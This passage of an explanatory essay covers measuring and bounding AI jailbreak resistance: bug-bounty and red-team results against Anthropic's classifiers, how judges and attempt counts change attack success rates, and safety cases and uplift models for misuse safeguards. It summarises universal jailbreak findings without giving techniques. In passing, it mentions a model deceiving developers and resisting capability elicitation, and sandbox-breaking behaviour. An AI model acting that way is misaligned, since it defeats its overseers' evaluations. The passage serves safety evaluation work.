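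This result is evidence about effort and can't be converted into a percentage of attacks resisted. An hour may contain one long conversation or fifty short prompts. Participants also chose each prompt based on what had happened before, so their prompts aren't a random sample of any population of attacks. The result also ignores partial success, even though nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions in sufficient detail.

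Anthropic's safeguards report shows that a system can withstand thousands of hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak and still let some attacks through. The system that did so blocked only 93.1% of the bug-bounty attacks, compared with 98.3% for the newer filters.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the contest asked for a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. Anthropic asked for a universal one because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which building a weapon takes several steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful participant. If there are ten independent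 steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6%.

They present this as an illustration rather than an estimate. It is rough because an attacker who fails at a step can try again. The argument for counting only universal jailbreaks is weaker if a single answer could do serious harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is lower against threats that need little guidance.

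One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let participants see some text after the filter had flagged it, so they didn't count it. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the filters, but a claim about the whole system should include it. Anthropic's later safeguards report treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

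### Turning hours into a rate

A two-number statement about hours requires a model of how breaches arrive over time. The simplest is a Poisson process, in which they arrive at random at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

e^(−rT)

This equals 5% when r is about 3/T, which is the rule of three with hours in place of attacks. After 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, one could therefore be 95% confident that such a jailbreak takes more than 1,000 hours to find on average.

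The number of hours is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues derived it from usage logs, which they calibrated against participants' reports. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is a cautious summary. They warn that relying on participants' reports may have made the estimate too high.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened another version of the system to the public for a week, this time with eight questions. Four participants got past all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The table applies the constant-rate model to both tests and to a test of newer filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

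| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% lower bound on average hours per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bug bounty | 4,720 | 0 | 1,576 |
| Public test, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 780 |
| Newer filters, 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | 579 |

These bounds depend heavily on how long each test lasted, so they don't show which system is most resistant. The newest filters have the lowest bound mainly because people spent the least time attacking them.

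The public test also casts doubt on the constant rate. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If successes arrived at a constant rate and effort was the same every day, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would be (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. A more likely explanation is that success takes a long period of work by the same person. The safeguards report estimates that the four needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each.

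Participants in the first bug bounty spent an average of 26 hours each. If a universal jailbreak of that system also took at least 33 hours, many of the 4,720 hours came from people who stopped too early to find one. In that case, with the same total of 3,000 hours, 300 people working ten hours each would find nothing, while 30 people working 100 hours each might well succeed. A developer who reports total hours should therefore also say how they were divided among people.

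Treating each person as one trial avoids the model of arrival times. If the 183 participants were a random sample of some population of attackers, one could be 95% confident that at least 98.4% of that population would fail to find a universal jailbreak in similar amounts of time. The public test doesn't allow the same calculation, because the published count leaves out everyone who failed to get past the first question. Anthropic's announcement describes 339 people trying to break the system, but its chart shows that 339 is the number who got past that question.

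### What later tests found

Cunningham and colleagues also report further attacks on filters of the earlier design. Red teamers sent these filters about 695,000 queries and found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", methods that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the methods worked on all eight questions, and the red teamers who found them estimated that this took an average of 27 hours.

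The later test doesn't disprove the 2025 result, because its filters were smaller and protected a different model. The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. But the later test does show that "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" isn't true of the design in general.

Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against their newest filters. That is 0.005 per thousand queries, the lowest rate of their four systems, compared with 0.019 for the earlier design. A single vulnerability is weak evidence of an improvement. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, and vulnerabilities turned up independently, a split at least this favourable to the new filters would occur about 15% of the time. The 95% upper bound for the new filters is 0.024 per thousand, above the rate observed for the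 earlier design.

Restating this result as 95% confidence that at least 99.997% of queries fail would be arithmetically correct but misleading, because most of these queries were steps in a search for a method that works. Once the search succeeds, the attacker and anyone he shares the method with can reuse it on most of the questions.

Results also depend on who the attackers are. In about 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the filters, bug-bounty participants found no method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bound calculated from a bounty therefore applies to the people who took part, and more capable attackers may need fewer hours.

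Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report makes one numerical forecast about the whole set of protections, including how quickly the company can repair them. Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is a resistance rate of at least 80% to 90%, measured over days instead of attacks, but Anthropic doesn't state its confidence in the forecast. Testing it would be slow because a jailbreak that is public on Monday may well still be public on Tuesday, so a year of monitoring would provide far fewer than 365 independent results.

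Some statements from 2026 are harder to restate as bounds. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" of the model's cybersecurity protections, and the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar statement. To derive a bound from either, a reader would need to know how many people tried to jailbreak the model, for how long and with what access.

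The reader would also need to know what counts as critical. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has five levels, and "critical" is the highest. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easily attackers can obtain it. A jailbreak can therefore be a breach in the ordinary sense without being critical. Its score may also fall over time even if the model doesn't change, because the scale measures the added ability against the other tools available at the time.

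Showing that two systems are equally resistant takes even more data. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.2 are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, although the newer safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. This claim matters because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the safeguards are what allow the company to offer Fable to all users. If testers ran 1,000 attacks on each version and 10 succeeded against each, they still couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, that the newer version's attack success rate was 0.7 percentage points higher.

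### How the judge and the number of attempts change the rate

Even when a report gives every count, the result may depend mostly on how the testers defined success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. They used three judges. One looked only for common refusal phrases, another was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

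For one attack method, the phrase-matching judge counted 144 successful attacks in 150 cases, and the language-model judge counted 4. On Qwen3-8B alone, the counts were 48 out of 50 and zero. With 95% confidence, the Qwen3-8B results support a resistance rate of at least 0.7% under the phrase-matching judge and at least 94.2% under the language-model judge. When the researchers reviewed 50 responses from another model, they found that 31 neither refused the request nor answered it, which phrase-matching counts as a success. The language-model judge seems more accurate here, but nobody had checked its accuracy in this setting.

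The number of attempts also changed which attack looked stronger. One method beat another by 64% to 32% when it could draw up to 25 responses per request and the other could draw only one. When both could draw at most five, the first method lost by 16% to 66%. The researchers also let the first method run fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

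In a third experiment, the researchers used no attack. All three judges found that Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when each of the 50 plain requests was made once. This supports at least 94.2% resistance per attempt, with 95% confidence. When the researchers made each request 100 times, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, which supports only about 38% resistance to someone who asks 100 times. One of the researchers read the answers informally and judged that 42% of the requests had received a harmful one.

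Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers define success precisely and state whether the rate counts single responses or requests with at least one success. Testers should give the limit on attempts and the rule for stopping, and preferably show how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. They should also run the requests without the attack, using the same number of attempts, so that readers can see how much the attack adds. They should check the judge against independent labels, and shouldn't use the model that guided the attack as the judge. They should also repeat the complete test to see how much the results vary. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't done this, so they don't claim that the differences they found are statistically significant.

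### A model report

The company with 5 breaches in 100 attacks could report its result in a few lines, with invented details here for the version and the pool:

> We tested version 3.2 of the assistant with the same filters that customers will use. We drew 100 attacks at random from our pool of 4,000, in proportion to how often we expect each to occur, and ran each attack once. Two people read every response and counted a breach if it gave specific help with the forbidden request. They found 5 breaches, so the observed resistance rate is 95%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound (Clopper-Pearson) of 89.8%. We fixed the number of attacks in advance and ran no other tests on this version. The bound assumes that our readers made no mistakes and that we release the version we tested. It applies to single attempts from our pool, in the proportions we used. It does not apply to attackers who try repeatedly,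 adapt to the assistant's responses or use new kinds of attack.

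## How should doubts about the assumptions lower the confidence?

The company's bound holds only if its assumptions do, and nobody can be certain of that. Suppose a new version of the assistant resists all of 58 fresh attacks. An assessor who starts from a uniform prior then has 95% credence that it resists at least 95% of attacks, *provided the assumptions hold*. She thinks there is an 80% chance that they do. Her credence in the claim overall is

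0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × x = 0.76 + 0.2x

where x is her credence in the claim if the assumptions fail. The result is 76% if x is zero and 96% if x is 100%.

The right value of x depends on what has gone wrong. If the judge can't recognise breaches at all, the clean test provides no evidence and x is her prior credence of 5%. If the pool contains stronger attacks than customers will face, the claim is probably true anyway and x is high. With x at 50%, her overall credence is 86%.

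The 95% in this formula must be a credence, so an assessor who has only a confidence level needs a prior to use the formula.

She also has to decide how closely the assumptions must hold. No pool of attacks matches real use exactly, so if she required an exact match, the 80% would be zero. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call useful simplifications of this kind "felicitous falsehoods" and ask whether they are true enough for the decision at hand. Her 80% should be the chance that any errors in the assumptions are too small to matter for that decision.

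The adjustment makes the most difference to extreme claims. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard assuming its main argument is correct. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator and concludes that the upper limit on its risk mostly reflects the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

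### Why more attacks of the same kind don't help

The company could test more attacks from the same pool with the same judge. The table assumes that these extra tests give no information if the assumptions fail, so x stays the same.

| Attacks, all resisted | Credence if the assumptions hold | Overall, with x = 0 | Overall, with x = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 95.2% | 76.1% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 79.6% | 89.6% |
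| 200 | 99.997% | 80.0% | 90.0% |

With x at 50%, her credence can never exceed 90%, even after a million attacks. A very long clean run may make her more suspicious of the test, as in the earlier example of correlated results. Checking the assumptions can raise her credence further. If the company tests only 58 attacks but gives her good reason to raise her confidence in the assumptions from 80% to 95%, her overall credence is about 93%.

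Some doubts can go into the calculation instead. The company measured how often its judge recognised real breaches, and including that rate lowered the bound after 100 clean attacks from 97.0% to 94.5%. The assessor can now worry less about missed breaches, because the new bound already allows for them. This works only for doubts that the company can measure. For the rest, she needs some way of judging the whole argument.

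### Safety cases

A safety case sets out such an argument in full, with its evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, under which the argument covers a given use in a given environment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

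Feakins and colleagues criticise the way AI researchers use safety cases, which tend to begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout their development, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. A resistance rate on its own is open to the same criticism because it doesn't explain why attacks fail.

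In 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to part of a safety case about cyberattacks, using details invented for illustration. In their example, the developer claims it could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises its safety case within another five days, and the system goes offline within one more. A side-claim adds that there are no delays between these steps. Each smaller claim has its own evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. For example, a successful shutdown drill is good evidence only if staff would behave the same way in a real emergency.

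Assurance 2.0 has three stages. The developer first builds the argument so that each step follows logically from the claims and evidence below it. Critics then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. One defeater in the example is that managers under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. The developer must either answer each defeater or change the system or the argument. In the last stage, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

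Barrett and colleagues recommend that some of the critics come from outside the company, because developers want their own systems to turn out safe. Outside review takes time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes six reviewers who each spent about a day a week for three months on one published safety case, developing counter-arguments as well as looking for individual errors.

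### Probabilities inside and outside the case

A probability can be part of the claim that a safety case supports. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%. The company's two-number claim is of this kind, and the test results and calculation would be part of the argument for it. A probability can also come from outside the case, when a reader of the finished case judges how likely its argument is to be right. In the assessor's formula, the 95% comes from inside the case and the 80% from outside.

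Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer calculations made inside the argument when the aim is to make a strong case for a number. An argument about a particular system can use whatever theory fits that system, and engineers can change the design if the number is too low. Calculations made outside the argument apply the same general rules to every case.

In fields such as aviation, a developer can also justify a probability indirectly by following a standard that sets how much safety work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues knew of no such standard for frontier AI.

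### Combining the doubts

The assessor might reach her 80% by considering four assumptions separately. Suppose she gives 90% to the attack pool being representative, 95% to the judge being good enough, 95% to the attacks being sufficiently independent, and 99% to the company releasing the version it tested. Assurance 2.0 has two ways to combine such figures. The *product* method multiplies them:

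0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 80.4%

The *sum of doubts* method adds up what is missing from each and subtracts the total from 100%:

100% − (10% + 5% + 5% + 1%) = 79%

The methods give nearly the same result here, but they can differ a lot when the doubts are large. Barrett and colleagues assigned the seven parts of their example illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 17%, while adding up the doubts gave 150%, which left no confidence.

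They then calculated how probable each part would need to be to reach 95% confidence overall. If all seven parts are equally probable, both methods require about 99.3% for each. With 20 parts, the figure would be roughly 99.75%, and with 100 parts, 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues thought even 99.3% would be extremely hard to justify for judgements such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. A complete safety case would also have many more than seven parts.

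These requirements may be too strict. The product method assumes that the parts are independent, but the same rushed team might both choose a poor attack pool and train a poor judge. If failures tend to occur together, the chance that every part holds is higher than the product. For the assessor's four assumptions, it could be as high as 90%, the figure for the least certain one. Subtracting the sum of the doubts gives a lower limit of 79%, which is valid however the doubts are related, for the same reason as the Bonferroni correction. Barrett and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the sum also assumes independence.

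Both methods also treat every part as necessary, but a claim can be true even when one of the arguments for it fails, which is why the assessor's formula includes x. Since each extra part can only lower the result, a thorough case scores worse than a careless one that omits its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that this makes the results more subjective and harder to reproduce.

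### Different kinds of evidence

A developer can gain more from a second line of evidence that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose the assessor, now at 86%, hears that an outside team has tested the assistant with its own attacks and its own judge. She thinks the assistant had a 90% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. After a pass, her credence is

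(0.86 × 0.9) / (0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.3) ≈ 95%

If the outside team had borrowed the company's attacks and judge, the assistant might have had a 90% chance of passing whether or not the claim was true, and her credence would have stayed at 86%. Barrett and colleagues make this point with a formula from Assurance 2.0, in which new evidence adds the most support when it would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone but unsurprising if the claim is true.

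*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a newer method that combines probabilities differently depending on how independent and diverse the smaller claims are. This addresses the main weakness of the two simple rules, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

Many engineers doubt that anyone can quantify confidence reliably. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with such arguments, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one positively. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett and colleagues concluded that the overall figure means little by itself but helps to compare versions of an argument. In their example, answering the doubt about monitoring would raise the overall figure from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. That is a reason to work on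 monitoring first, even if none of the three figures is accurate.

### Asking language models for probabilities

Barrett and colleagues also tried to get the missing probabilities from a language model. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. For the experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The researchers ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

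The researchers first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But the panel also gave less extreme probabilities, and good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated.

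The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters were to prove justified. It put seven of them at between 62% and 73%. It put the eighth, that a model would deceive its developers and resist their attempts to draw out its abilities, at 19%. The standard deviations over ten runs were only 4 to 7 percentage points, which shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that its estimates are accurate. The panel's fifty copies of one model probably share the same mistakes, and there is no record of how these defeaters turned out to check the estimates against. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

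### From resistance to risk

Whether to release a system also depends on how much harm the remaining breaches could do, so even a well-founded credence in "at least 95% resistance" doesn't settle the decision. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) connect resistance to harm by measuring effort. Their imaginary developer wants to show that its assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm, such as deaths per year.

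Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person has completed after a given amount of time. The developer tests some defences separately. For example, it lets the red teamers keep their accounts and adds the time they would have lost to bans, which it estimates with a second team. It then combines the results into a curve that shows how long an attacker needs to get any number of requests answered.

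The developer puts this curve into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. For each situation, the model calculates

expected harm = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Suppose a harmful project takes ten weeks with an unprotected assistant, and one in ten people who finish the work succeed. If 20 people a year would spend ten weeks on it, two succeed on average. If safeguards add 20 weeks and only two people a year would spend 30 weeks on it, the average falls to 0.2. Some people might also succeed without any assistant. If the project then takes 40 weeks and one person a year would persist that long, the average is 0.1. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.1 successes a year, compared with 1.9 for the unprotected one.

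Effort can be a better measure than a percentage for this decision because it includes what an attacker loses with each failed attempt. Suppose two assistants both resist 95% of independent attempts, so an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to succeed. If the first lets him try again every minute, he needs about 20 minutes. If the second bans his account after every failure and a new account takes a day to set up, he needs almost three weeks, and far fewer people would keep trying for that long.

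A modest error in the estimated effort can greatly change the estimated risk. If the safeguards in the example added 15 weeks instead of 20, and five people a year would spend 25 weeks, the assistant would add 0.4 successes a year, four times as many as before. A developer should therefore use a cautiously low estimate of the effort. The number of determined attackers is also largely an expert guess. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They try to make its assumptions cautious, for instance by hiring red teamers who are more skilled than the novices they represent and paying the red teamers for success. Their approach also works poorly where a few answers are enough to do serious harm.

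### After release

Somebody may publish a universal jailbreak, which would let everyone else attack the system with almost no effort. The UK's AI Security Institute took part in Clymer and colleagues' work, and its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, warns that new methods will appear after release and that more people will be looking for them. The developer they describe therefore keeps its red team working and has it search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

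To check that a month is fast enough, they simulated the sudden failure of all safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because each attempt at serious harm takes a long time. A month would be too slow if an attacker could cause the harm within days.

Monitoring can limit the damage if the original claim is false, though it may not make the claim more likely to be true. Suppose there is a 14% chance that the assistant resists less than 95% of attacks. If the company would notice and fix the problem before serious harm in three of every four such cases, the chance of an uncorrected weakness is 3.5%. That estimate depends on the new assumptions that the company will detect attacks designed to avoid notice and will restrict a product its customers are paying for. Clymer and colleagues suggest rehearsing the response before release, which would at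 least show whether the staff can carry it out in time.
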